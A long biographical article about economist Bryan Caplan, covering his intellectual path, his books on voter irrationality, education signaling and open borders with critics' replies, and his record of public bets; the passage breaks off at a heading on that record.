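# Bryan Caplan: economist, George Mason professor and public bettor

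## Education, George Mason University and the blogs

Bryan Caplan (born 1971) is an American economist and a professor at George Mason University in Fairfax, Virginia. He works mainly in public choice, the branch of economics that studies how voters, politicians and officials behave. He is a libertarian and has written contrarian books for general readers on voters, schooling and immigration. People who follow debates about artificial intelligence know him mostly for his 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will wipe out humanity. Caplan bet that there would still be people on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030. In April 2026 he made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, as Caplan (2026) reported on his blog, *Bet On It*.

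### From Ayn Rand to Berkeley

Caplan described his early thinking in *Intellectual Autobiography of Bryan Caplan*, a 2003 essay for a collection of libertarian memoirs. It starts in a journalism class at Granada Hills High School in California, where a friend showed him a speech about money from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. He read the whole book just before his senior year, spent a couple of months defending Rand's philosophy, Objectivism, as devil's advocate, and then found that he believed it. Objectivists hold that reality does not depend on anyone's mind, that reason can grasp it, that people should pursue their own interest, and that laissez-faire capitalism is the only just social system.

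He then read a library copy of John Hospers's *Libertarianism*, which contained economic arguments his teachers had never mentioned. One was that a drug regulator may kill more people by delaying good medicines than it saves by blocking bad ones. He tried such arguments on the people around him, and most rejected even the ones he thought were truisms. He later called this reaction central to his mature research on why voters hold on to mistaken economic beliefs.

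Caplan heard of Murray Rothbard, the economist who did most to develop anarcho-capitalism, through a member of the Libertarian Party. Anarcho-capitalists think that private firms should supply everything the state does, including courts and police. They usually propose that people subscribe to a protection company, much as they buy insurance, and that the companies agree on arbitrators to settle disputes between their customers. Caplan at first thought the theory had to be wrong and looked for a refutation. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which argues that a minimal state could grow out of competing protection firms without violating anyone's rights, left him underwhelmed. A member of an Objectivist discussion group gave him a pro-anarchist essay by Roy Childs and a rebuttal of it, and Caplan preferred the essay. In the summer of 1989 he met Rothbard at a seminar at Stanford.

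Caplan took his BA in economics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1993. His hundred-page senior thesis there, "The Economics of Non-State Legal Systems", combined Rothbard's case for a private legal order with the economic analysis of law that the jurist Richard Posner had made popular. Rothbard had defended the private legal order as a package, but Caplan treated dispute resolution, rule-making and enforcement as separate services, partly in the hope of persuading skeptics. Someone who objects to private police may still accept private arbitration, which firms already use. Caplan returned to arbitration in a 1994 magazine article and in a 2008 law-journal article with the economist Edward Stringham.

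Caplan's admiration for Rothbard himself was less lasting. Around 1990 Rothbard gave up his lifelong support for free immigration, arguing that immigrants could draw on the welfare state. Ten years earlier he had called the same argument a scandal when the Libertarian Party's presidential candidate made it. Caplan regarded the reversal as a betrayal, and opposing immigration restrictions has been one of his main moral causes since.

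Two people he met at Berkeley changed how he argued. One was Michael Huemer, a fellow student who later became a philosophy professor and who persuaded him that some knowledge needs no proof. The idea goes back to Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher of common sense, who thought that demanding proof of the self-evident led to pointless skepticism. Huemer counted certain moral truths as self-evident too. Rand had tried to derive the wrongness of murder from self-interest, which she defined as what suits the life of "man qua man". Caplan came to think this circular, because whenever an act she condemned plainly served the person doing it, she declared it contrary to that kind of life. He now takes the wrongness of murder as a moral fact in its own right. In 2022, in the first post of *Bet On It*, he described himself as the world's most energetic promoter of Huemer's *The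 Problem of Political Authority*, which argues that governments have no special right to do what would be wrong for a private person.

Bill Dickens, who was not a libertarian, taught Caplan's introductory economics course and supervised his independent study of the critics of Keynesian economics. During the study they often talked for more than an hour a week, and they later exchanged hundreds of emails. Dickens was already known for a model of cognitive dissonance he had developed with George Akerlof, in which people have some choice over what they believe and may prefer a comfortable belief to a true one. Caplan's later theory of rational irrationality closely resembles this model. It holds that people indulge false beliefs when being wrong does them almost no harm.

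### The break with Austrian economics

Caplan arrived at Berkeley calling himself an Objectivist in philosophy and an Austrian in economics, but had dropped both labels by the time he left. By "Austrian" he meant the school of Ludwig von Mises and Rothbard, whose members reason from the logic of choice and distrust mathematical and statistical methods. After finishing his doctorate, he set out his objections to the school in a web essay, "Why I Am Not an Austrian Economist", and in 1999 he published a journal article on its foundations.

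Caplan's main complaint, as he summed it up in 2003, concerns what a preference is. Mises and Rothbard allowed economists to speak only of preferences that people reveal in action. Rothbard used this rule to reject indifference curves, which join combinations of goods a person likes equally well, because he held that to act is always to prefer one thing to another. He also held that voluntary trade always benefits someone and harms nobody, which economists call a Pareto improvement. He reasoned that the two traders show by trading that they expect to gain, while a bystander who only complains reveals no preference. Government action, he argued, could never be a Pareto improvement, since the need for force proves that at least one person is worse off.

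Caplan answered that he knows from introspection that he has preferences he never acts on, and that it is overwhelmingly probable that other people do too. Once an economist admits such preferences, Rothbard's conclusions no longer follow. A voluntary deal can hurt a third party, such as a man who hates the new bar next door but does nothing except grumble. A tax can benefit someone who is forced to pay it, such as a taxpayer who privately thinks a flood wall is well worth the money. Whether a given trade or tax helps everyone becomes a question of fact. Caplan called the Austrian rule "crude behaviorism", after the psychologists who would study only outward conduct, although Austrian economists pride themselves on understanding action from the inside.

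An Austrian can coherently reply that economics is the study of action and that wishes nobody acts on belong to psychology, but this does not justify Rothbard's conclusions about welfare. If economics excludes losses that nobody acts on, an Austrian economist can say only that nobody has *demonstrated* a loss from a trade. The case for the market depends on the stronger claim that nobody has suffered one.

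Caplan also rejected the Austrian school's refusal to put numerical probabilities on one-off events. Huemer had changed Caplan's mind on this point in 1992, and it later mattered for Caplan's betting. Caplan argued the matter with Jörg Guido Hülsmann and Walter Block in the *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics* in 2001, and with Block again in 2003. In 2002 he debated his colleague Peter Boettke, a leading member of the school, under the title "Why I Am Not an Austrian Economist... and Why You Shouldn't Be Either".

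Caplan's break with the Austrian school changed his methods more than his politics. He still credits the Austrians with asking big questions, preferring elementary theory to mathematics, and seeing that competition depends less on how many firms an industry has than on whether the law keeps rivals out. But he gave up the hope of settling policy questions by definition. Much of his later work on voters relies on survey data, which Mises and Rothbard would have thought a poor foundation for economic theory.

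### Princeton and a single job offer

Princeton was the only top-five doctoral program to offer Caplan both tuition and money. Before he started there, an internship in Germany fell through, and the Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organization, found him a place in its summer program in Fairfax. Tyler Cowen, an economist at nearby George Mason University, was a visiting speaker. Over lunch, Caplan steered the conversation to an article Cowen had recently published against anarcho-capitalism. He soon wrote a response and gave it to Cowen along with his undergraduate thesis. Cowen enjoyed the argument and told him to keep George Mason in mind.

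Cowen's "Law as a Public Good" (1992) challenges libertarians by arguing that rival protection firms can keep the peace only if they cooperate, recognizing one another's arbitrators and refusing to deal with outlaws. Firms that can cooperate that well can also collude to fix prices, shut out newcomers by refusing to arbitrate with them, and end up as something very like a state. Caplan and Stringham published a full reply in 2003, "Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation". They argued that a common standard enforces itself, because a firm that abandons it loses the benefit of dealing with everyone else, whereas each member of a price-fixing pact profits by secretly undercutting the others. Firms' ability to maintain a common standard is therefore no evidence that they could fix prices. The distinction is sound but does not fully answer Cowen, because protection firms, unlike ordinary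 cartels, can expel a price-cutter from the system that settles its customers' disputes. The remaining disagreement is over whether the other firms would carry out that threat when peace with the expelled firm is worth money to them.

Caplan thought Princeton emphasized mathematics over economic intuition, though he thought highly of Ben Bernanke's course on monetary economics. He put his energy into a website, where he posted an "Anarchist Theory FAQ" and an online Museum of Communism about the crimes of Marxist-Leninist governments. He described his dissertation, on the economics of state and local government, as "plain vanilla" and unpleasant to write. He finished it in four years and received his PhD in 1997. On the job market he had nine interviews, one campus visit and one offer, the last two from George Mason.

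According to the *Curriculum Vitae* on George Mason University's site, Caplan became an assistant professor there in 1997, an associate professor in 2003 and a full professor in 2010. He turned every chapter of his dissertation into an article, then moved to the subject he cared about, the irrationality of voters. In 2003 he said he wanted to revive the view of 1970s Chicago economists that markets work well and governments badly, but to blame voters instead of special interests.

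### The George Mason circle

In his autobiography, Caplan named five colleagues among his favorite intellectuals: Cowen, Boettke, Robin Hanson, Don Boudreaux and Alex Tabarrok. Cowen has written on the economics of culture, among many other subjects. Tabarrok works on innovation, patents and the regulation of medicines, and he and Cowen run Marginal Revolution, one of the most widely read economics blogs. Hanson, who began as a physicist, is known for his work on prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events, and for arguing that much human behavior serves hidden motives such as showing off.

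Caplan and his colleagues do much of their arguing in public, on blogs or in debates before the university's student Economics Society. In a 2005 debate there, Larry Iannaccone, an economist of religion, explained churches by the costs and benefits of belonging to them. Caplan objected that the same account fits fraternities and chess clubs equally well, and that it leaves out doctrine, which sets a religion apart.

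In 2009 Caplan debated Hanson on "Liberty versus Efficiency", with Hanson defending efficiency. In this sense, a policy is efficient if those who gain from it would pay more to have it than those who lose would pay to stop it. Liberty and efficiency can conflict, though free-market economists usually expect them to agree. Suppose a town would pay $10,000 to silence an unpopular preacher who would pay only $6,000 to go on. Efficiency then favors silencing him, and a defender of liberty has to say that the sums don't matter. Caplan, influenced by Huemer, can say this because he relies on the intuition that some acts are plainly wrong, however much people would pay for them. This argument offers little to an opponent who does not share that intuition, while Hanson's standard at least gives people with different moral views a quantity they can measure.

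They have worked together despite their quarrels. Caplan and Cowen wrote an article on cultural competition for the *American Economic Review* in 2004. Caplan and Hanson have interviewed guests together for a University of Texas podcast. Caplan is also writing *Blockade*, a graphic book on trade, with Boudreaux and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith. Caplan's blog lists it for the fall of 2027.

### EconLog and Bet On It

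Caplan found his first regular audience outside the universities through this circle. He wrote as a guest on Marginal Revolution in July 2004 and in 2005 joined EconLog, the economics blog that the educational foundation Liberty Fund runs on the site Econlib. His curriculum vitae lists him there from January, and on March 7 the blog announced that he had moved from guest to co-blogger (Econlib 2005). He stayed for seventeen years and wrote thousands of posts.

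Cowen joked early on that Caplan was "not really a blogger", because he paid so little attention to the news. In *A Fond Farewell to EconLog* (2022), Caplan agreed, saying he had wanted to write short essays that would still be worth reading years later. He published his last EconLog post on February 28, 2022, and opened Bet On It the next day. The Salem Center for Policy, part of the business school at the University of Texas at Austin, hosts the new blog. Caplan had spent about four months of the Covid pandemic there as a visiting scholar, and the center made him the blog's chief writer and editor.

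In the blog's first post, Caplan promised to be open about his libertarianism and to avoid arguments that libertarians find tempting. He called it "silly" to claim that government always fails. He usually argues that politicians win votes with policies that sound good but work badly, and he often adds that they should never have promised those policies.

In a post of September 15, 2026, *Could You Get It If You Were Rich?*, Caplan disputed a standard argument for regulating product quality, which holds that buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so they will not pay extra for quality and sellers stop supplying it. Caplan replied that the rich do get high-quality goods, so the market will supply quality to those who pay, and ordinary buyers go without because they would rather keep the money. Dirty air is a real market failure under his test of whether the rich can get the good, since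 a rich person in Los Angeles breathes the same air as everyone else. The test works less well where the rich pay for a private inspector or a specialist's advice, because their success then does not show that an ordinary buyer could have told the good product from the bad. One reader objected that even rich customers struggle to find reliable cars and blenders.

The Salem Center still hosted Caplan's blog in July 2026, according to the biography *Bryan Caplan* on Libertarianism.org. His *About the Blog* lists four lesser posts besides his professorship at George Mason: visiting senior scholar at the Salem Center; senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason; adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington; and affiliated faculty at a research institute of Middle Tennessee State University. That list was still online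 in March 2026, but it is some years old, since it describes his 2024 book on housing as forthcoming. He has also taught for a few weeks as a visiting professor at the University of Austin, a new private university separate from the University of Texas. The University of Austin's president, Carlos Carvalho, founded the Salem Center and was running it when Caplan moved his blog there.

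## The arguments of his main books, and the replies

### The Myth of the Rational Voter

Caplan's first book, published in 2007, asks why democracies adopt policies that most economists consider harmful, such as tariffs and tight limits on immigration. Public choice economists usually blamed rational ignorance, the idea that voters sensibly spend little time studying policy because one vote almost never decides an election. Caplan agrees about the incentive but thinks that ignorance alone would do little damage. If 900,000 of a million voters know nothing and choose at random, they split about evenly, and the 100,000 who understand the subject decide the result. Political scientists call this the "miracle of aggregation". Caplan's central claim is that it fails because uninformed voters tend to make the same mistake.

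In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan explains voters' shared mistakes with a theory he calls "rational irrationality". He assumes that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and that some false beliefs harm the believer more than others. A nationalist likes to think that foreign goods are junk, but if he shops accordingly, he pays too much for worse products. People therefore indulge a comforting belief less when it harms them more, much as they buy fewer oranges when oranges get expensive.

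A voter's expected loss from voting on a false belief is close to zero. Suppose a policy would cost a voter $1,000, and his ballot has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether it passes. If he wrongly believes the policy is good and votes for it, his expected loss is $1,000 divided by 10 million, or $0.0001. In general the expected loss is *pD*, where *p* is the chance that his vote decides the outcome and *D* is what the better policy is worth to him. A shopper who makes a $1,000 mistake loses the whole $1,000. Caplan concludes that people who shop carefully can still vote carelessly.

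Caplan describes rationality as being on "standby", meaning that people believe what they like until they sense that an error could hurt them. They don't have to do any calculation, or know the truth and then suppress it. His students get angry when he tells them that high wages can cause unemployment, yet none of them asks for a million dollars a year on a job application. Stalin let ideologues wreck Soviet genetics but protected physicists from a similar purge because he wanted an atomic bomb. Caplan thinks an offer to bet has a comparable effect, because people could suddenly lose money by being wrong. He concedes that such cases illustrate the theory but don't prove it.

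His main evidence that voters tend to err in the same direction is the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. The *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University put the same questions to 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists, as Caplan explained in an article for the Mercatus Center. He sorted the disagreements into four biases. One is anti-market bias, a tendency to underrate what markets do. Seventy-four percent of the public blamed high gasoline prices on greedy oil companies, compared with 11 percent of the economists. Another is anti-foreign bias, a tendency to underrate the benefits of dealing with foreigners. Forty-seven percent of the public thought "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80 percent of the economists thought it was no reason at all.

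Make-work bias is a tendency to judge an economy by its jobs instead of its output, and so to see saving labor as a loss. Caplan's counterexample is farming, which employed nearly 95 percent of Americans in 1800 and 3 percent in 1999. The people no longer needed on farms produced other things. Pessimistic bias is a tendency to exaggerate economic problems and underrate the economy's recent past, present and future performance.

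Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, tested whether the economists disagreed with the public because they were rich, secure in their jobs or right-wing. He estimated how income, job security, ideology and other traits were related to people's answers, then used the results to estimate what ordinary Americans would say if they shared the economists' circumstances. The gap narrowed only mildly when he allowed for income, income growth, job security, race and gender. It widened a little when he also allowed for party and ideology, because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat.

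Economists, then, do not think as they do simply because they are well off or conservative, but that does not show they are right. Jeffrey Friedman, a political theorist, objected that a doctorate shows only that someone has absorbed what the faculty believes. Some of what economists believe has also changed since 1996. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that Chinese imports had raised unemployment and lowered wages in the American districts most exposed to them. Their finding gives the public's worries about foreign competition more basis than Caplan's survey suggests, though it does not make tariffs a good policy.

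Friedman made his objection in a November 2006 online debate at Cato Unbound. His larger complaint was that Caplan mistook ignorance for irrationality. He argued that economics is counterintuitive and most people have never heard its arguments, so they may all make the same mistake without wanting to be wrong. The Overcoming Bias post *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* similarly suggests calling the four tendencies "correlated errors" if they come mainly from not knowing economics. Caplan replied that ignorant people would suspend judgment and be grateful for information, whereas people who have never studied trade hold firm views on it and get angry at anyone who questions them. Their anger does show that they care about the belief, but the theory also predicts that they would drop it if holding it hurt them enough, and Caplan's evidence for that is mostly anecdotal.

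The philosopher Loren Lomasky criticized Caplan in the same debate and later reviewed the book in *Swing and a myth* (2008). Lomasky and Geoffrey Brennan had developed a rival theory, expressive voting, in which people vote as fans cheer, to show where they stand. In a passage quoted in *Expressive voting* (2011), a post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour, Caplan distinguished the theories by saying that expressive voters know feel-good policies are ineffective, while irrational voters believe they work. Both kinds of voter may cast the same ballots, so election results alone can't be used to tell which theory is right. Surveys of people's beliefs are better evidence, and in them the public does seem to believe what it says about foreigners and oil companies.

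In the debate, Lomasky argued that American voters choose candidates and leave policy to full-time legislators. Many voters cannot name their own representative, so they can hardly control how he votes on ethanol subsidies. They can, however, vote out a government that has performed badly. Caplan answered that a politician still gains by taking the popular side, since a few voters are watching and none will punish him for agreeing with the majority. He challenged his critics to name unpopular existing policies, and said that the typical respondent in opinion surveys usually favors the status quo. The surveys are fair evidence that policy matches opinion, but weaker evidence that opinion shapes policy, because people may come to accept the arrangements they live under.

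Rupert Read, another philosopher, was much more hostile. In "Economist-kings?" (2010), written after the financial crisis, he accused Caplan of celebrating markets just when they had failed and governments had rescued them. He also said it was false that individual voters have no effect on elections. Caplan wrote that the chance of deciding a large election is "approximately zero". The difference between that and zero hardly matters to a selfish voter, but it matters a great deal to an unselfish one, and Caplan himself holds that people vote for what they think is best for society. If the policy in the example cost each of 300 million people $1,000, the total would be $300 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing it would be worth $30,000 to the country. A voter who valued a stranger's dollar at one hundredth of his own would have about $300 worth of reason to get the answer right.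 Caplan doubts that people value their votes so highly, and guesses that a poll tax of a couple of hundred dollars would cut turnout in a presidential election from 50 percent to 5 percent.

Caplan's main remedy is to leave more decisions to markets. In the 2006 debate he also suggested letting the president's Council of Economic Advisers strike down "uneconomical" laws and giving college graduates a second vote, as Britain did until the late 1940s. He called these ideas eccentric and did not expect a majority to vote for them. David Estlund, the third critic, replied that knowing what ought to be done does not entitle anyone to rule, and that no survey can settle whether it does.

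Estlund also suspected a double standard, because the voters Caplan calls irrational are the same people he trusts as customers. Consumers who underestimate global warming harm everyone, as voters do. Caplan's theory predicts this, because people lose little by holding a false belief when the harm falls on strangers, and air pollution is one of his own examples. His argument therefore supports markets where buyers bear the consequences of their own mistakes more strongly than it supports leaving pollution or infectious disease to private choice.

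### The Case Against Education

Educated Americans agree with economists more often than other Americans do. In 2010, Caplan and Stephen Miller reported that this apparent effect of education shrank sharply once they accounted for intelligence. Schooling may be credited with effects that come from traits students already had. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), Caplan raises the same doubt about education's effect on pay.

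Caplan accepts that educated people earn much more, and that a good student is usually wise to stay in school. He disputes the usual explanation, which economists call human capital, that school teaches skills and employers pay for them. His alternative is signaling, an idea that the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973. Suppose half of workers are diligent and produce $60,000 a year, while the other half are careless and produce $40,000. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay everyone about $50,000. If only the diligent can bear to finish a degree, employers can safely pay graduates $60,000, even if the courses taught them nothing.

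Caplan thinks a degree signals intelligence, conscientiousness and conformity together. An employer could measure intelligence with a short test, but the test cannot show that someone will do dull work on time for four years. Applicants who offered a cheap substitute for a degree would also seem unwilling to follow rules, which employers dislike.

Much of his evidence concerns how little students retain and use. Adults forget most of what they learned in school beyond basic reading and arithmetic, and psychologists find that training in one subject rarely improves performance in another. Students look for easy A's, which makes little sense if employers reward what they learn. Jobs that once required only a high school diploma now often require a college degree, even though the work has hardly changed.

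The evidence with the clearest numbers is the sheepskin effect, the extra pay that comes with finishing a degree. If employers paid for skills learned in class, someone who left college after three of its four years would get about three-quarters of a graduate's extra pay. In the average study that Caplan reviewed, the final year raised pay 6.7 times as much as an ordinary year. The degree is then worth 9.7 ordinary years (three plus 6.7), of which 5.7, or about 59 percent, are a bonus for finishing. Caplan treats this as the minimum share due to signaling, since the earlier years may carry some signal too.

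Caplan's best guess for signaling's share is about 80 percent, though he did not calculate it from a single body of data. One reason he goes above the sheepskin figure is that an extra year of school raises a person's income by much more than an extra year for everyone raises national income. If the personal gain were 10 percent and the national gain 2 percent, four-fifths of the student's gain would come from moving ahead of other people. Caplan concludes that governments in the United States, which spend over $1 trillion a year on education, should cut that spending sharply and offer more vocational training like that in Germany and Switzerland.

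Labor economists have replied to each step of his argument. People who finish college differ from those who drop out, and employers may be paying for those differences rather than for the degree. To avoid this problem, Damon Clark and Paco Martorell compared students who barely passed their high school's final exit exam with students who barely failed. The two groups had nearly the same skills, but those who passed were much more likely to hold a diploma. The diploma made little or no difference to their later earnings, which is hard to reconcile with a strong signaling effect. But the finding applies to weak high school students, and a college degree might still be a powerful signal.

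Fabian Lange asked how long a signal can last. A supervisor sees a new worker every day, so a misleading degree should lose its value. Lange estimated in 2007 that employers correct half of their initial error about a worker within three years, and that signaling therefore explains less than a quarter of the return to schooling. Caplan answers that people without the credential seldom get a job where they could prove themselves, and that employers who discover a mediocre graduate are reluctant to fire him or cut his pay. He may be right about this, and Lange's estimate also relies on test scores, so it understates signaling if employers take longer to observe conscientiousness than intelligence.

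The comparison between countries is the weakest part of the case. National statistics on schooling are full of errors, which make the effect of education look smaller than it is. Ángel de la Fuente and Rafael Doménech (2006) compared several data sets for rich countries and found larger effects on growth in the better data. Caplan points to an error in the opposite direction, since rich countries can afford more schooling and some of the apparent effect of education is really an effect of wealth. Neither error's size is known well enough to support a figure as precise as 80 percent. The evidence that signaling explains some of the payoff to education is much better than the evidence that it explains as much as Caplan claims. His case for deep cuts depends on how much it explains, because schooling would be a much better public investment if even half of its payoff came from building skills.

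### Open Borders

Caplan used immigration in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* as an example of a policy the public gets wrong. He made his full case against immigration restrictions in *Open Borders: The Science and Ethics of Immigration* (2019), a nonfiction comic drawn by Zach Weinersmith of the webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal*. His moral argument is that a government needs a very good reason to stop a willing worker from taking a job with a willing employer. His economic argument is that the restrictions waste an enormous amount of labor. A person who moves from a poor country to a rich one usually produces several times as much without learning new skills, because he works with better equipment in better-run firms. If a builder's output rises from $5,000 a year to $25,000 when he moves, keeping him at home costs the world $20,000 a year.

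Caplan argues that open borders would roughly double the world's annual economic output. The figure comes from a 2011 research survey by the development economist Michael Clemens. In the studies Clemens collected, the estimated gains from removing all barriers to migration ranged from 67 to 147 percent of world output. In *Open Borders*, Caplan and Weinersmith add that open borders could end absolute poverty.

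These numbers come from models, since no one has tried open borders on a global scale. The gains would be that large only if a large share of workers in poor countries moved and rich countries stayed about as productive as they are now. Wage comparisons show that one more migrant gains a great deal, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a billion people came.

Caplan also offers milder measures for people he does not persuade, which he calls keyhole solutions, after surgery through a small incision. If immigrants burden the welfare state, a government can deny them benefits. If they lower some natives' wages, it can charge them an entry fee or a special tax and give the money to those natives. It can also require a language test or withhold the vote. Each measure addresses a particular complaint and still leaves the migrant much better off than exclusion would. Caplan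 thinks the complaints are exaggerated. He argued in the 2006 debate that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive, because most are young and most public spending goes to the old, women and children.

Reviewers disagreed about how well the book deals with objections. *Open Borders* (2020), a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called most of the arguments sophisticated and mentioned Caplan's treatment of crime, terrorism and migrants from low-trust societies. In the conservative *National Review*, Kevin Williamson wrote that the case was well presented and worth attention, but complained that Caplan oversimplified and skipped some obvious counterarguments.

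Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason, has made a more specific objection. In *Hive Mind* (2015) he argued that a country's average test scores are much more strongly related to its prosperity than a person's own score is to his wage, because capable people cooperate better and choose better governments. In *The Culture Transplant* (2022) he added that migrants bring attitudes to trust, saving and government from home and pass some of them on to their descendants. If Jones is right, mass migration could damage the institutions that make rich countries worth moving to. It might also slow the research that a handful of countries do and everyone else depends on.

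Entry fees and benefit rules do little about this, since Jones is concerned with the migrants' grandchildren, who would be voters. Caplan relies instead on assimilation and on the size of the gains. He planned to raise his evidence from international adoption in an April 2026 discussion of culture with the geneticist Razib Khan. Children adopted from poor countries by families in rich ones grow up with the habits of their new home, so traits fixed at birth cannot explain most of the difference in habits. But adoptive parents, unlike immigrant parents, already belong to the host culture, so the evidence cannot show how quickly immigrant families would assimilate.

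The size of the gains matters more if everyone's welfare counts equally. Suppose open borders would double world output at today's productivity, and nearly everyone ended up in the rich countries. Productivity there would have to fall by half before the world as a whole was worse off. Their existing residents could lose from a much smaller fall. Caplan and Jones therefore disagree partly about how well migrants assimilate and partly about how much a government owes to foreigners.

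### Later books

Caplan followed *Open Borders* with a second comic, *Build, Baby, Build* (2024), illustrated by Ady Branzei, which blames expensive housing on the rules that stop people from building it. Since 2022 he has also published collections of his blog essays, including *Self-Help Is Like a Vaccine* (2024), *Pro-Market AND Pro-Business* (2025) and *You Have No Right to Your Culture* (2026). In the title essay of the last, he argues that a culture consists of other people, and that nobody has a right to have other people live a certain way. Two more books were still unpublished in December 2026. In *Acknowledgements for Unbeatable*, Caplan says he has sent the final text of *Unbeatable: The Brutally Honest Case for Free Markets* to the University of Chicago Press, which plans to publish it in the spring of 2027. The book starts from social desirability bias, the tendency to say what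 sounds good instead of what is true. In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Social Desirability Bias*, Caplan concludes from this bias that most supposed market failures are successes. The other book is a comic on trade, and in *Blockade* he traces the idea for it to President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025.

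## Public betting and what his record shows

Caplan's theory of rational irrationality implies that people will be more careful about what they believe when money is at stake. Since at least 2007 he has offered public bets on unemployment, inflation, elections, gasoline prices and the European Union, usually for $100 or less. By his own count he has won every one that has come due. He takes this as evidence that his judgment is better than his opponents'. Critics reply that he mostly bets on things that were very likely to happen.

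### Why he bets

From childhood through his twenties, Caplan thought that only fools bet. He credits Robin Hanson with changing his mind. By January 2016 Caplan was calling intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards".

Caplan's philosophical reasons for betting predate his friendship with Hanson. In 1992, Huemer talked him out of the Austrian school's rejection of probabilities for one-off events, and Caplan came to see probability as a degree of belief. On this view, anyone who feels surer of one thing than of another is already using probabilities, even without putting numbers on them.

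In *Probability, Common Sense, and Realism* (2001), Caplan defended this view against two Austrian critics. He pointed out that every event is unique if one looks closely enough, so a ban on probabilities for unique events would rule out all probabilities. He also argued that people act on probabilities they cannot state. Someone who thought he had a 90 percent chance of being murdered in his neighborhood would move away, and someone who thought the chance was zero would stop taking precautions. Most people do neither, so their belief must lie in between.

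The murder example shows that beliefs come in degrees, but not that they are precise enough for a figure like 37 percent. A bettor does not need that much precision. If he risks *L* dollars to win *W*, he profits on average when his chance of winning is above *L*/(*L* + *W*), so he only has to decide whether he is more confident than that. The threshold is 50 percent at even odds, and 10/11, or about 91 percent, if he risks $10 to win $1. A pundit who calls something certain and then refuses even odds is either less sure than he sounds or has some other reason to decline. In *A Bet Disconcerts Him*, Caplan found the same idea in Immanuel Kant, who observed that a man may speak with complete assurance and bet one ducat on his opinion, but hesitate to bet ten.

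In the first post of Bet On It, Caplan wrote that two people who want to bet must first turn vague words into a precise statement, which shows them how much they really disagree. He also thinks readers can judge how far to trust a bettor by his results over many years.

He put these ideas into a pledge, the Bettor's Oath, which the forecasting website Metaculus quotes in part. People who take the oath promise that if someone challenges a statement they make, they will bet on it, restate it more carefully or take it back. When nobody is there to challenge them, they promise to choose their words as if other oath-takers were listening. They also promise not to shame opponents who lose. In *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan explained that he wanted to separate thinkers who state their views clearly from those who exaggerate and then pretend that events have proved them right.

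Tyler Cowen feared that an obligation to bet would tax ideas. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners criticize them. Cowen had also suggested that scholars' investments are their real bets. Caplan answered that someone who holds an index fund is betting only on how economic policy, the economy's resilience and much else together affect share prices, whereas a separate bet can isolate one question.

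Honest people can have good reasons not to bet. The economist Scott Sumner, who blogged alongside Caplan, listed his own on Econlib in December 2024. Winning $50 would not change his life, chasing strangers for payment would annoy him, and he would not stake a large sum of the family's money without asking his wife. He also thinks that recessions and big swings in inflation are mostly impossible to forecast, and that economists should study policy instead. These reasons show that Caplan's insults are too broad, though they are a weaker excuse for a commentator who makes confident forecasts every week.

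Several of Caplan's readers complained that his stakes were too small to prove courage. Small stakes make it harder for an opponent to use fear of losing money as an excuse to decline, but they also make it easier for the opponent to accept a bad bet for fun or to make a point, which matters when counting Caplan's wins.

### Three bets he won

In 2009 the American unemployment rate rose above Europe's for the first time in decades, which delighted defenders of European labor regulation. Caplan offered to bet that European unemployment would be higher than American unemployment over the following decade. The writers he had in mind declined, even when offered a head start of one percentage point. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, accepted a $100 bet with a bigger head start. For Caplan to win, unemployment in the EU-15, the EU's members before its 2004 enlargement, had to average at least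 1.5 points more than the American rate from 2009 through 2018. Caplan announced his victory in a post excerpted in *This betting victory brings my record to 19 wins, 0 losses* (2019).

Quiggin's loss showed that European unemployment was higher, but not why. The debt crisis in Greece, Spain and other eurozone countries also raised European unemployment in those years, so Caplan could have won even if labor regulation does less harm than he believes.

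In September 2013, Cowen bet Caplan that American unemployment would not fall below 5 percent in the next twenty years. Cowen would owe Caplan $10 as soon as it did, and Caplan would owe Cowen $1 if it had not by September 1, 2033. Caplan could therefore expect to profit if his chance of winning was above 1 in 11. He had won by February 2016.

Cowen said the episode showed what was wrong with betting on ideas. He wrote that betting locks people into positions, makes them root for one outcome, turns the result into a status contest and leaves the winner celebrating. He thought Caplan should have asked whether the labor market had really returned to normal, since wages were still weak. In a line-by-line reply, Caplan said that rooting does no harm when neither bettor can affect the outcome, and that pundits who never specify what would count as winning celebrate all the time. He welcomed being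 locked in if that meant stating his position clearly.

Cowen was right that the unemployment rate leaves a lot out. It counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall when some of them give up. But he chose to give long odds on that rate, and his forecast was wrong. His worry that betting locks people into their views is harder to dismiss. As one reader remarked, people already struggle to abandon a view they have stated in public, and a bet makes it a matter of winning or losing.

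The third bet began in April 2008 with an argument over whether the EU was about to break up. Caplan would pay $100 if any of the thirteen member countries with more than 10 million people officially withdrew before January 1, 2020, and would receive $100 otherwise. Britain voted to leave in June 2016. That November Caplan wrote that he would pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before". Britain left on January 31, 2020, thirty days after the deadline, so Caplan won the bet.

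Mark Steyn, a conservative commentator who had taken the other side, conceded without complaint. In a passage Caplan quoted, Steyn wrote that he had asked himself only whether voters would turn against the EU, whereas Caplan had foreseen the obstacles that would delay an exit after they did. Readers on Caplan's blog disagreed about how much credit he deserved. One called the win a technicality. Another replied that losing would have been the technicality, because the original dispute was about the collapse of the EU and only one country had left. The outcome supports Caplan on the EU's survival, but he would have lost the bet with a few weeks' difference in Britain's negotiations, which would not have changed the EU's strength.

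### The record

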